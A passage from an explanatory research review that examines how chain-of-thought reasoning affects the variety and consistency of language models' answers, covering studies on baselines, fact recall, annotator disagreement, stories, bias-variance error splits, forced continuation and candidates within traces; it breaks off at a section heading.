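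These experiments compare a model with itself, so differences in training mostly can't explain the results. However, a model with reasoning switched off may still reason in its visible answer, so the experiments may not fully separate reasoning from no reasoning.

### Models often reason when asked for a direct answer

*Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) examines 20 published comparisons of chain-of-thought prompting with direct answers. In 16 of them, the model could still write out its working before giving the supposedly direct answer.

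To find out how much this matters, the researchers gave 29 open-weight models the same questions under three conditions. In the chain-of-thought condition, they asked the model to reason step by step. In the requested baseline, they asked for only the final answer. In the forced baseline, they wrote the opening of the answer into the model's reply and let it generate at most 16 more tokens, which left no room for reasoning.

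Requested answers were longer than 16 tokens 43% of the time on both GSM8K and MATH-500, and 32% of the time on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of logic and language tasks. Some long answers just restated the question. But on MATH-500, a judge model found a real reasoning step in 68% of the long answers, compared with at most 1% of the short ones. Even when the prompt forbade any working under any circumstances, the models wrote long answers a third of the time.

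The effect on measured gains can be large. Qwen4-Max, a commercial model, answered 398 MATH-500 questions with its reasoning mode off. Chain-of-thought prompting raised its accuracy by 2.7 percentage points over the requested baseline and by 16.0 points over the forced one. Its requested answers were long 79% of the time. If long requested answers are as accurate as chain-of-thought answers and short ones are as accurate as forced answers, the gain over the requested baseline should be

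(1 − 0.79) × 16.0 ≈ 3.4 points

which is close to the 2.7 that Ariel and colleagues measured. The choice of baseline also changed which of two models gained more from chain-of-thought in about one pair in five. Among eight models with a built-in reasoning switch, it reversed the order of 11 of 28 pairs on GSM8K.

The forced baseline also has problems, because starting a model's reply and cutting it short can change the answer. On MATH-500, short requested answers were correct 24.3% of the time, and forced answers to the same questions were correct 27.9% of the time. The baseline also requires an interface that lets the evaluator write the start of the reply. The current flagship models of three leading developers no longer accept requests with reasoning switched off, so evaluators who want a direct answer from these models can only ask for one or write the start of the reply themselves.

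Ariel and colleagues measured accuracy, mostly with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token. They did not measure how much repeated answers vary, but the same problem should affect that comparison too. Suppose that, on a particular question, a model reasons in a share w of its requested answers. Its answer distribution is then a mixture:

m(requested) = (1 − w) × m(direct) + w × m(reasoned)

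A model that sometimes reasons when asked to answer directly can bias a comparison of answer entropy in either direction. Suppose its direct answers are spread evenly over four options, with an entropy of 1.39 nats, and its reasoned answers are always 12, one of those four. If the model reasons in 80% of the answers it was asked to give directly, the entropy of those answers is 0.59. A researcher would then measure a narrowing of 0.59 instead of 1.39, less than half the true value.

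Suppose the direct answer is always 18 and the reasoned answer is always 12. Both have zero entropy, but if the model reasons half the time, the requested answers have an entropy of 0.69. Reasoning would then appear to make the answers more consistent when it had only changed them from 18 to 12.

### Facts: more answers that are right every time

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested whether thinking helps models recall facts, and whether it does so merely by making their answers more varied. They wrote questions about 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as where the band Oasis played its first show. Each of 13 models answered each question eight times at a temperature of 1, with and without thinking. The Gemini and GPT-5 models were trained to think and have a setting for it. GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3 were not, so the researchers prompted them to reason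 step by step.

For 12 of the models, they plotted the share of questions that each model answers correctly with probability at least p. If k of n samples are correct, they model the number of correct answers in a new set of n samples as a binomial variable K with success rate k/n. A question counts towards the share if

P(K ≥ pn) > 0.5

with pn rounded up to a whole number. With n = 8, this gives the same result as simply counting the questions with at least pn correct samples, because the median of K is k. For example, after one correct answer in eight, the chance of at least one in a new set is 66%, but the chance of at least two is only 26%.

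The measure tests whether the model can produce the right answer at all when p = 0.125, much like pass@8, and whether it is right at least seven times out of eight when p = 0.875.

#### Why variety alone cannot explain gains above 0.5

A model that always gives the same wrong answer can improve at low thresholds just by varying its answers more. Calderon and colleagues give the example of a model that goes from eight wrong answers about Oasis to two right and six wrong, so it now sometimes gives the right answer but is still usually wrong.

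Higher thresholds, such as 0.5, are different. If thinking acted like a higher temperature, it would flatten the answer distribution but keep the answers in the same order. An answer with a probability above 0.5 must be the most likely one, and flattening lowers the probability of the most likely answer without letting another overtake it. Flattening therefore can't raise any answer from below 0.5 to above it. If thinking increases the share of questions whose correct answer has a probability above 0.5, it must be shifting probability towards correct answers.

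All 12 models improved at low thresholds. At high thresholds the results differed:

- Six models trained to think (Gemini 3 Pro and Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini) improved across the whole range.
- GPT-4.1, with prompted reasoning, improved modestly.
- Three Gemma 3 models, with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, got worse with prompted reasoning.

For the Gemma 3 models, the share of questions with at least one correct sample rose, while the share with at least seven fell. More questions therefore had between one and six correct samples, so the models' correctness varied more.

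Added variety would produce this pattern. Suppose a model answers each easy question correctly 95% of the time and each hard one 2% of the time, and prompted reasoning changes these rates to 80% and 15%. On a hard question, the chance of at least one correct answer in eight samples rises from 15% to 73%. On an easy question, the chance of at least seven correct answers falls from 94% to 50%. With equal numbers of easy and hard questions, average accuracy barely changes, from 48.5% to 47.5%.

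#### What thinking might be doing instead

Calderon and colleagues argue that thinking helps models trained to think recall facts they have stored. They count a fact as stored if the model, without thinking, can complete the original Wikipedia passage or answer a question placed after that passage. They count it as known if the model is right more than half the time on each of four questions, which ask about the fact in both directions and in two wordings. In the models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that a model did not know without it, but less than 20% of the facts that were not stored.

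This fits the idea that thinking aids recall, but a model that has stored one fact has probably also stored related facts and could infer the answer from them. Calderon and colleagues consider inference less likely because none of the questions needs several steps of reasoning.

Prompted reasoning recovered less. The percentages published by Calderon and colleagues imply that it recovered about 34% of stored but unknown facts for GPT-4.1, 21% for Gemma 3 27B and 11% for Gemma 3 4B. If reasoning rarely leads to the stored fact, the extra text may mostly give the model more chances to reach a different answer. But the models also differ in size, data and other training, and none was tested both before and after being trained to think, so the experiment can't show that this training causes the difference, as Calderon and colleagues acknowledge.

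The headline figures for known facts can hide the losses. The right-hand numbers in this table include every fact that a model knew with thinking, without it, or both:

| Model | Known without thinking | Known in at least one mode | Change at high thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.4% | 87.7% | better |
| GPT-5 | 61.8% | 84.1% | better |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.0% | 75.9% | better |
| GPT-4.1 | 66.1% | 76.7% | slightly better |
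| Gemma 3 27B | 36.8% | 45.8% | worse |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10.5% | 14.6% | worse |

A fact that a model recalled without reasoning but not with it still counts in the second column, so that column can never be lower than the first. Gemma 3 27B appears to gain nine points from reasoning even though the model became less reliable.

The thresholds show that, with thinking on, trained models' answers cluster narrowly around the right answer on more questions. When at least seven of eight samples agree, the entropy of the eight answers is at most 0.38. But the thresholds track only correctness, so they don't show whether answers became narrower overall. Testing that would require grouping the wrong answers too, then comparing entropy with and without thinking.

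### Questions on which people disagree

A narrow answer distribution is usually desirable when a question has one right answer, but it can be a mistake when a model is supposed to represent people who disagree. If 60% of readers consider a post hateful and 40% do not, a model that outputs "hateful" every time fails to represent the 40%.

#### Closer to people's judgements after reasoning

*Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared seven reasoning models' answer distributions with human ones, both before any reasoning and after a complete trace. The human answers came from ChaosNLI, in which 100 people judged each item. In two of its three parts, people decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, they choose the better of two hypotheses about a pair of observations. The study took each model's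 distribution from its scores for the answer options and measured the difference from the human distribution using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.

Divergence from the human distribution fell after reasoning in 19 of 21 comparisons, by between 0.003 and 0.032. Both exceptions came from Seed-OSS, a 36-billion-parameter model. Accuracy, which depends only on the top answer, rose for every model on two of the three parts but fell for five of the seven models on the third, MNLI. On MNLI, a Qwen3 model's accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.4%, while its divergence fell from 0.093 to 0.080.

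Chen, Hu and colleagues also gave each model the traces written by the others. The trace almost entirely determined the top answer. On MNLI, all seven models scored 64.4% after reading Qwen3's traces and 60.9% after reading Olmo 3's. The source of the trace explained 99.5% of the variance in accuracy between pairings of trace and model. It explained 8.7% of the variance in divergence, while the model reading the trace explained 83.3%.

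They conclude that reasoning determines the top answer, while the model's existing tendencies determine how it spreads probability over the others. The effect on the top answer may be nearly automatic, because traces usually end by stating a conclusion. When the researchers cut the traces to 60% of their length, the source explained 8.5% of the variance in accuracy, compared with 65.2% when they kept 90%.

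These scores measure certainty within a single trace, not variation between traces. The fall in divergence is therefore good evidence that the scores after a trace resemble human opinion slightly more, but it provides little evidence about whether repeated answers would.

#### Where annotators disagree most

Ni, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, asked models to predict how people would label hate speech, emotions in online posts and preferences between chatbot responses. They compared instruction-tuned models, with and without prompted reasoning, to DeepSeek-R1 and four models distilled from it. They call all five RLVR models, although the four distilled models learned to reason by distillation. Only the comparison between instruction-tuned models with and without prompted reasoning holds the model fixed.

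For each dataset, the study used 200 items on which between a third and a half of annotators held the minority view. Each model estimated the share of people who would choose a label, and was scored by how far its estimate was from the true share. Prompted reasoning brought the instruction-tuned models closer to the true share in 70% of 50 comparisons, but the reasoning models beat the instruction-tuned ones in only 18%.

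The detailed results give exactly 18% if a reasoning model counts as better only when it beats the instruction-tuned model both with and without prompted reasoning. Compared only with the instruction-tuned model without reasoning, the reasoning models did better in 25 of the 50 cases. So they were clearly worse than the better of the two alternatives, but no worse than the instruction-tuned model answering directly.

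Prompted reasoning helped in 24 of 25 comparisons when the prompt had no worked examples, but in only 11 of 25 when it included five examples with the human percentages.

Ni and colleagues suggest that training on problems with definite answers makes reasoning models less sensitive to differences between people. They read 40 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, an instruction-tuned model, gave very different predictions. R1 tended to apply the annotation guidelines as if everyone would read them the same way, while V3 more often accounted for people's different backgrounds. The explanation is plausible, but the sample is small and the two models differ in more than their reasoning.

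#### Repeated answers to the same items

All these figures concern percentages that the models stated. A model could state that 40% of people disagree and still choose the same label every time. Ni and colleagues also sampled ten labels per item and used their frequencies as the model's distribution, which is closer to the question of whether reasoning narrows repeated answers. Averaging their published results over the five datasets, without worked examples, gives these distances from the human split:

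| Model size | Instruction-tuned, no reasoning | Instruction-tuned, prompted reasoning | R1-distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 0.319 | 0.368 | 0.372 |
| 14B | 0.460 | 0.378 | 0.363 |
| 32B | 0.453 | 0.389 | 0.376 |
| 70B | 0.467 | 0.403 | 0.385 |

At the three larger model sizes, both kinds of reasoning brought the sampled labels closer to the split among human labels on every dataset, but at 8B both moved them further away.

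Part of the larger models' improvement probably comes from more varied answers. At least a third of people took each side of every item, so a model that always gave the same label would be at least 0.333 away from the human split. Distances around 0.46 suggest that the models without reasoning gave nearly the same label every time. On the chatbot preferences, prompted reasoning reduced the distance from 0.433 to 0.298 for the 14B model and from 0.429 to 0.327 for the 32B model. Both reduced distances are below 0.333, so each model's labels must have varied on at least some items. On the other datasets, the distances stayed above 0.333, and choosing the majority's label more often could explain the improvement.

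It's debatable whether a consistent answer was a mistake in this part of the experiment, because the prompt asked for the label most people would choose. A model that followed it perfectly would give the same answer each time. Stated percentages reflected disagreement more closely than sampled labels did in 98% of comparisons on these items.

### Stories

Stories have no correct answer, so a change in their variety can't be a side effect of a change in accuracy. D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, had models write two short stories for each of 44 prompts from an online writing forum. They then took one story as a reference and asked which of two others had the more similar narrative. A model's self-similarity is how often, when one of its stories is the reference, its other story is chosen over one from a different source.

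A small model trained on GPT-5's judgements chose the winners in the comparison with and without reasoning. It agreed with human annotators 77% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 86% of the time.

Qwen3-30B's stories became somewhat more alike with thinking on, as self-similarity rose from 83.5% to 89.8%. The result for OLMo 3.1 is unclear. The paper says the Think version had lower self-similarity than the Instruct version, "at 93.5 vs 89.8", but the same sentence lists the thinking version first for Qwen3. In that order, the OLMo numbers would mean the Think version had higher self-similarity, so either the order or the word "lower" must be wrong. The OLMo versions are also separately trained models, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

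Self-similarity is also a relative measure, so it can rise because a model's two stories become more alike or because they become less like the competing stories. With 44 prompts and an imperfect judge, a difference of about six points in one model is weak evidence of narrowing. D K and Hatzel conclude that reasoning has at best a mild effect that depends on the model family. This fits the small increase in variety that Karouzos and colleagues found in creative writing when they suppressed the Think models' reasoning.

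The difference between models and people was much larger. In the main comparison, which used a different automatic judge, most of the larger models had a self-similarity between 80% and 90%, compared with 30.8% for human writers.

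## Does longer reasoning make answers more or less consistent?

The effect depends on why the reasoning is longer. When a model happens to reason longer on some runs than others, its errors on the longer runs tend to be less consistent. Raising the reasoning budget for every run makes errors slightly more consistent in most of the models tested. When researchers force a model to continue after it has tried to stop, its accuracy eventually falls and its responses become more varied.

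A model may reason for longer because a question is hard, so experiments can isolate the effect of extra reasoning only by controlling its length, either by setting a reasoning budget or by forcing the model to continue.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

Much of the evidence comes from Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They wanted to know whether advanced AI is more likely to fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by making unpredictable mistakes. They split a model's error on each question into two parts:

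error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is how far individual samples fall from that average. Error-incoherence is the total variance over all questions divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model repeats the same errors on every sample, and 1 if its answers to each question vary but average out to the correct one.

The calculation is easiest to follow with the Brier score, one of the measures of error in the paper. Each answer to a multiple-choice question becomes a list of numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, and the error is the squared distance from the correct list. If a model chooses option a with probability m(a) and the correct option is c, this gives

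error = 2(1 − m(c))

variance = 1 − Σ m(a)²

and bias² is the difference. Suppose a model improves on a question where it only ever gives the correct option or one particular wrong one:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct option | 40% | 80% |
| Wrong option | 60% | 20% |
| Error | 1.20 | 0.40 |
| Bias² | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Variance | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Error-incoherence | 0.40 | 0.80 |

The variance fell by a third, but error-incoherence doubled because bias fell even more. If a model always gives the same wrong answer when it errs on a question, its error-incoherence on that question equals its accuracy. A rise in error-incoherence therefore doesn't show that answers have become more varied. A model that guesses at random also scores below 1. With four options, its error is 1.5 and its variance is 0.75, so its error-incoherence is 0.5.

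The paper's main results use a version based on KL divergence, which compares probabilities on a logarithmic scale. That version can be more extreme, since nearly all the error counts as variance if each sample is a single letter and the correct letter is the most common. Hägele and colleagues report that the two versions gave qualitatively similar results.

### How the experiments worked

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all with reasoning. They drew at least 30 samples per question, enough for stable averages over a whole benchmark but not necessarily for single questions.

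- **GPQA and MMLU** are multiple-choice tests. GPQA has graduate-level science questions. Each question appeared with ten different sets of worked examples, with three samples for each set, so the measured variance includes the effect of changing the prompt. In the main results, Sonnet 4 and the two OpenAI models stated a probability for every option instead of choosing one.
- **SWE-bench** asks a model to fix real software problems by taking a series of actions. The error depends on which unit tests the resulting code passes.
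- **Safety questions** ask, for example, how a model would react to being disconnected. Some had answer options. For open-ended versions, which have no correct answer, the study measured only how much the embeddings of the answers varied.

### Longer reasoning goes with less consistent errors

The study first sorted questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average. Error-incoherence was higher on questions with longer reasoning. Bias and variance both increased with length, but variance increased faster. On GPQA, the trend was almost the same for every size of Qwen3, even though the larger models were more accurate. The safety results are weaker evidence of a general pattern, because for the multiple-choice versions the paper shows only the question sets with noticeable trends.

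Accuracy fell as reasoning got longer, so the questions with long reasoning were also the harder ones. But more mistakes do not automatically raise the share of error that comes from variance. In the example above, a less accurate model has lower error-incoherence. The higher error rate on harder tasks, which led a commenter on a forum post about the paper to call the result trivially obvious, is therefore not enough to explain it. The harder questions must also include more that the model gets right on some runs and wrong on others.

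Mistakes in the answer keys could explain part of this difference. If the key to an easy question is wrong, a good model will give the same "wrong" answer every time, which counts as bias. The calculation assumes no such mistakes, but MMLU has enough of them that researchers made a corrected version.

Hägele and colleagues then split each question's samples at the median reasoning length to hold difficulty fixed. On GPQA, the longer half had much higher error-incoherence than the shorter half but similar accuracy. On SWE-bench, samples with more actions than the median showed the same pattern.

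This result is more informative about how much answers vary. When every sample is a single option, the Brier error depends only on accuracy, so if accuracy is equal, a larger share of error from variance means more variance in absolute terms. The same should roughly hold when models state probabilities. Longer traces therefore do seem to lead to more varied answers to the same question.

### Long traces are not a random sample

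The median split doesn't show that the extra reasoning causes the extra variation. The forum post *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that, for many questions, a long plausible argument can justify more of the answer options than a short one. If so, the result would reflect the questions rather than the models.

Alternatively, something early in a run may make it both long and unpredictable. Suppose a model finds a familiar method in half of its runs and answers quickly, always getting question A right and always giving the same wrong answer to question B. In the other half, it finds no familiar method, reasons at length and gets each question right half the time. Short and long runs are both 50% accurate, but error-incoherence is 0 for the short runs and 0.5 for the long ones. Stopping the long runs early would not make them consistent, because the lack of a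 familiar method causes both their length and their inconsistency.

Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, measured how much this kind of selection can distort accuracy results. Researchers often interrupt traces at various lengths, ask for an answer, and plot accuracy among the traces still running. If three of four running traces have the right answer, accuracy is 75%. If two of those three then finish, accuracy among the remaining two traces is 50%, even though no answer has changed.

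They therefore split the change in accuracy between two lengths into two parts. One is the change within traces still running at the later length, and the other is the change caused by other traces finishing. The table shows these changes in percentage points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens on MATH-500.

| Model | Accuracy of unfinished traces | Change within the same traces | Effect of traces finishing |
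|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B | −8.3 | +8.5 | −16.8 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | −4.4 | +20.0 | −24.4 |
| R1-distilled Llama 8B | −9.3 | +16.6 | −25.9 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | −2.6 | +7.6 | −10.2 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | +7.1 | +8.7 | −1.7 |

Traces that continued reasoning became more accurate on average in all five models. The usual curve, which tracks accuracy among unfinished traces, makes longer reasoning look harmful in four of them because correct traces tend to finish early and leave the sample. In the 1.5B model, Zhou, Rong and Lin found that accuracy among unfinished traces fell by 28.6 points between 4,096 and 16,384 tokens. The traces that continued over that range improved by 7.9 points, though a small decline is within the uncertainty.

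Longer reasoning sometimes makes a correct answer wrong. The researchers took 379 places in the reasoning where the 1.5B model already had the right answer and sampled four new continuations from each. Continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average. In 348 of the 379 cases, all four continuations kept the right answer, and a few problems accounted for most of the losses. These experiments track correctness, so they don't show how much the wrong answers varied. But they make it risky to infer the effect of more reasoning by comparing long and short traces.

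### Larger reasoning budgets

A reasoning budget is a setting for how much a model should reason. Because the experimenter chooses it, comparing budgets comes closer to measuring the effect of more reasoning. On GPQA, Hägele and colleagues tested the OpenAI models at low, medium and high settings, and Sonnet 4 with budgets from about 1,000 to 16,000 tokens. Larger budgets improved accuracy in every model, and error-incoherence fell slightly in all but Sonnet 4.

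If total error falls and variance makes up a smaller share of it, variance must fall too, so allowing more reasoning probably made the OpenAI models' answers more consistent. In Sonnet 4, total variance could have risen or fallen. The reductions in error-incoherence were much smaller than the gap between naturally short and naturally long traces.

The two findings are compatible because a larger reasoning budget could help a model recover on runs where it gets stuck, even if those runs are still longer and less consistent than the rest.

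It is unclear why a larger budget helps, since the developers have not published how these settings work. Hägele and colleagues suspect that models get better at noticing and correcting mistakes. They looked for signs of this in Qwen3 by counting how often the word "Wait" appeared relative to trace length. This frequency had no clear relationship with error-incoherence on GPQA, but on MMLU a higher frequency was associated with higher error-incoherence. The word is a crude marker of self-correction, so this is only weak evidence against their explanation.

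### Averaging several samples

Averaging reduces variance more reliably. If E samples are independent, the variance of their average is the variance of one sample divided by E, while the bias stays the same. Error-incoherence becomes

variance / (E × bias² + variance)

In the "after" column of the first table, bias² is 0.08 and variance is 0.32. Averaging four samples lowers error-incoherence from 0.80 to 0.50, and averaging 32 lowers it to about 0.11.

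Hägele and colleagues confirmed the 1/E pattern with 320 samples per GPQA question from o4-mini, averaging the stated probabilities in groups of up to 32. Any model with independent samples should show this pattern, so the result reveals little about reasoning. Averaging also doesn't help on questions that a model usually gets wrong, because the average settles on the wrong answer. They also point out that a model acting in the world often cannot undo its actions and try again.

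### The dispute over "incoherence"

Critics of *The Hot Mess of AI* mostly object to its claims about larger models and future risks. In the Qwen3 family, larger models had lower error-incoherence on easy MMLU questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, though the trend was noisy.

The paper also describes small transformers, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, trained to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. Error-incoherence increased as the models took more steps, and bias fell faster than variance as model size increased. The models always chose their most likely token, so the variance came from different starting points, not repeated sampling.

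In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the forum user RobertM argues that the word "incoherence" is misleading because a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as highly incoherent even though it almost never fails. RobertM also thinks the results provide almost no evidence about superintelligent systems, but accepts that the paper could have honestly reported a link between incoherence and task length.

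Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, replied that the team had revised its blog post to make clear that the measure is only the relative contribution of variance to error. He called the link with task length "extremely robust" and the link with model size complex. He was not responding to the objection about the median split. The link with task length could be robust without being causal, so his reply doesn't settle whether longer reasoning makes errors less consistent.

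### Forcing a model to continue

Another way to control length is to stop a model from ending its reasoning. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) did this with three R1-distilled models in *Does Thinking More always Help?*. Each time a model was about to end its reasoning trace, they replaced the end marker with the word "Wait" and let the model continue.

On GSM8K, the 1.5B model's accuracy was 82.2% with ordinary traces, which averaged 385 tokens. It rose to 87.3% at 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at 15,980. Accuracy rose and fell similarly for the larger models and on the other mathematics benchmarks.

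#### How added variance could raise and then lower accuracy

Ghosal and colleagues argue that the early gains are largely an illusion caused by more varied answers. They illustrate this with a model in which an answer is a number y, drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The reward is also a bell curve, centred on the best answer μᵣ with variance σᵣ². The expected reward is then

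exp(−(μᵣ − μ)² / 2(σ² + σᵣ²)) / √(2π(σ² + σᵣ²))

Increasing σ² has two effects. It makes the exponential larger, because more of the model's answers reach the region around μᵣ. It also makes the square root in the denominator larger, because the answers spread over a wider range and fewer land in any one place. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the expected reward is highest when

σ² = (μᵣ − μ)² − σᵣ²

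Suppose the model's average answer is 3 units from the best one and σᵣ² is 1. The expected reward is about 0.010 when σ² is 0.25, peaks at 0.081 when σ² is 8, and falls to 0.038 when σ² is 99. If the average answer is already within σᵣ of the best one, adding variance only lowers the expected reward.

So accuracy can rise and then fall without any change in the model's average answer. But the calculation assumes that extra reasoning changes only the variance, which is the point in dispute. If reasoning moved the average answer towards the best one and then away again, accuracy would also rise and then fall.

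The model also gives partial reward for near misses, while a mathematics answer is either right or wrong. This makes variance a less likely explanation of the early gain on GSM8K. Suppose the 1.5B model always got 82.2% of the questions right and always missed the rest. To reach 87.3% through added variety alone, it would have to get the missed questions right about 29% of the time and still get all the others right. But added variety should also make it miss some questions it used to get right. Better reasoning seems a simpler explanation.

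#### What the entropy measures

To test their explanation, Ghosal and colleagues sampled several answers after each inserted "Wait" and the reasoning that followed it. On GSM8K, the 1.5B model's entropy rose from 0.23 to 2.79 as traces grew from 385 to 6,136 tokens. On MATH-500, its entropy first rose from 0.02 to 0.12 while accuracy improved by 1.5%. At about 16,000 tokens, entropy reached 3.0 and accuracy was 78.3%. Entropy also rose in the 7B and 8B models.

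The reported values are too high to be the entropy of the final answers, which is how the paper describes them. If 78.3% of answers are correct, an average entropy of 3.0 would require the wrong answers to be spread evenly over about 90,000 values per question, or about 1,300 if the entropy is in bits. The measure probably includes differences in how the model words its response after the trace, so the increase may be partly or mostly in wording.

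Each entropy also comes from repeated answers to a single fixed trace, so these figures leave out the variation between fresh runs.

#### Is forced reasoning like natural reasoning?

When "Wait" appears in a model's trace after it has finished its working, the model may continue as if it had made a mistake. In one of Ghosal and colleagues' examples, a model correctly simplified √242 to 11√2. When it was forced to continue to 2,048 tokens, its trace repeatedly questioned the factorisation, and it finally answered 2. In natural traces, by contrast, uncertainty tends to fall. *Entropy After &lt;/Think&gt; for reasoning model early exiting* (2025) measured, at each point in a trace, the entropy of the first token that would follow if the reasoning ended there. This entropy started high, gradually decreased and levelled off when accuracy did.

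A single misleading sentence barely lowers accuracy if the model can keep reasoning afterward. Zhou, Rong and Lin took traces that had reached the right answer and inserted a sentence that claimed there had been an error and gave a wrong answer. The 1.5B model was right 32.2% of the time when it had to answer immediately and 93.6% of the time when it could continue reasoning, compared with 94.4% without the false hint. The decline that Ghosal and colleagues found may therefore depend on interrupting the model repeatedly, long after it would have stopped.

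Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, report that accuracy declines in the same way whether longer reasoning is forced or natural. They tested two 32-billion-parameter models on 60 competition problems. With forced continuation, the R1-distilled model's accuracy peaked at 55.8% at 12,000 tokens and fell to 54.9% at 16,000. Among natural traces, accuracy was 54.2% for those of 6,000–8,000 tokens and 47.3% for those of 12,000–16,000. But harder questions get longer natural traces, so the decline among natural traces could come entirely from selection.

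The paper's numbers also have problems. The models always chose the most likely token, and a single such run on 60 problems cannot produce an accuracy of 55.8% or 54.9%. The paper counts 79 changes from right to wrong after 12,000 tokens and 24 from wrong to right, which would be a net loss of 55 correct answers out of 60, but the reported accuracy fell by less than one point. The study is weak evidence about accuracy, and it has no repeated samples for measuring consistency.

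### Newer models

Hägele and colleagues did their research in summer 2025, and most of the other models in these experiments are small. Evidence on newer commercial models is limited and mixed.

*Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (2026) compared repeated coding runs by Claude Opus 4.6 and a newer generation of models. With higher reasoning effort, how well the finished software worked varied less from run to run. The study was observational and had only six or seven runs per setting, so a few unusual runs could have skewed the results. The paper also notes that some developers no longer let users lower the temperature of their reasoning models, so reasoning effort is one of the few remaining ways to influence consistency.

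Product recommendations did not become more consistent with longer reasoning. *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026) repeated the same requests and measured how much the recommended products overlapped, from 0 (none in common) to 1 (identical sets). Raising reasoning effort from low to high changed the overlap from 0.50 to 0.54 for one provider's model and from 0.61 to 0.59 for another's. After allowing for noise, the study estimated the effect at between −0.015 and +0.005. Because code either works or doesn't, extra reasoning can find and fix mistakes that would have made one run worse than another. But a product request may have many equally good answers, and longer reasoning gives a model no particular reason to choose the same one each time.

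## Do reasoning models consider more options?

Reasoning models usually write down more alternatives than instruction-tuned models do, but this doesn't necessarily make their final answers more varied. Most of what they write after reaching a first answer only confirms it. A model often settles on its answer near the start of the trace when the question is easy, though the answer can still change late when the question is hard.

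### Options within a trace and across samples

The claim that reasoning models consider more options can mean that a single trace contains more candidate answers or approaches, or that repeated runs of the same question end in more distinct final answers. These are separate claims, because a trace ends in only one answer no matter how many candidates it contains.

In the word problem whose possible answers were 12, 18 and 24, a model might try all three readings in every trace and always settle on 12. Each trace would then contain three options, but answer entropy would be zero. A model that followed one randomly chosen reading per trace would consider only one option each time, but its answers would vary from run to run.

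Candidates in one trace also differ from independent samples because the model can see the earlier ones when it writes the next. *Vector Policy Optimization* (2026), which trains models to write several answers in one output, points out that this lets a model avoid answers it has already given. But seeing those answers doesn't give the model an incentive to avoid them. When training used an ordinary fixed reward, the variety of answers stopped growing early. Seeing earlier answers also makes them easy to repeat.

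### An example with five candidates

Suppose a question has two plausible answers, A and B, and a model that answers directly gives A with probability 0.6. Now let the model draw five candidates inside each trace, independently and with the same probabilities, and answer with the most frequent one. A wins if it comes up at least three times:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

The probability of A rises from 0.60 to 0.68 whether or not A is right. If B is right, accuracy falls from 0.40 to 0.32.

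If B is right and the model can recognise it whenever it comes up, the model fails only when all five candidates are A. The chance of a correct answer is then

1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.92

The candidates are the same in both cases, and about 91% of traces contain both answers. Only the way the model chooses between them differs. Two other rules complete the picture:

| How the model chooses its final answer | Chance of A | Chance of B | Answer entropy |
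|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Takes the last of five candidates | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Takes the most frequent candidate | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| Picks at random between the distinct answers it wrote | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| Recognises B if it appears | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.27 |

Considering five options can therefore narrow the answer distribution, widen it or leave it unchanged. It improves accuracy only to the extent that the model can select the right option. If the last four options repeat the first, even the majority rule gives the same answer as the first option alone.

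### What traces contain

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel et al., 2025) divides 400 of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces into stages, which GPT-4o labelled and the researchers checked. The model usually restates the problem, breaks it into parts and works through to a first answer. It then goes through further cycles of reasoning, which often open with "Wait" or "Alternatively", before giving its final answer.

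In some of these cycles, the model tries a new approach and follows it to an answer. Such cycles are most common early in a trace. In many shorter cycles, the model either rechecks an approach it has already tried, which Marjanović and colleagues call rumination, or starts a new approach and drops it.

One of their examples asks how many ways eight people can sit at a round table if three of them want to sit together. The model first got 720, which is correct. It then fixed the position of one of the three and got 240, which is the number of seatings with that person in the middle. In the thirteenth cycle it reached 240 again by a similar route, and in the twentieth it got 480. The trace contains several candidate answers, but far fewer than it has cycles.

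Marjanović and colleagues compare the cycles to self-consistency sampling done one sample after another, much like the majority rule in the example above. The comparison is useful, but rumination makes the candidates far from independent. On harder mathematics problems, the traces also repeated more phrases verbatim and used a less varied vocabulary, so not all of the extra length went into new ideas.

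These patterns may not hold for every reasoning model. In preliminary tests, Qwen3 reasoned similarly to DeepSeek-R1, but OpenAI's gpt-oss reasoned very differently. DeepSeek-R1 learned partly from traces that its developers had filtered and corrected by hand, so some of its habits may be a writing style it picked up from them.

#### How often a later check changes the answer

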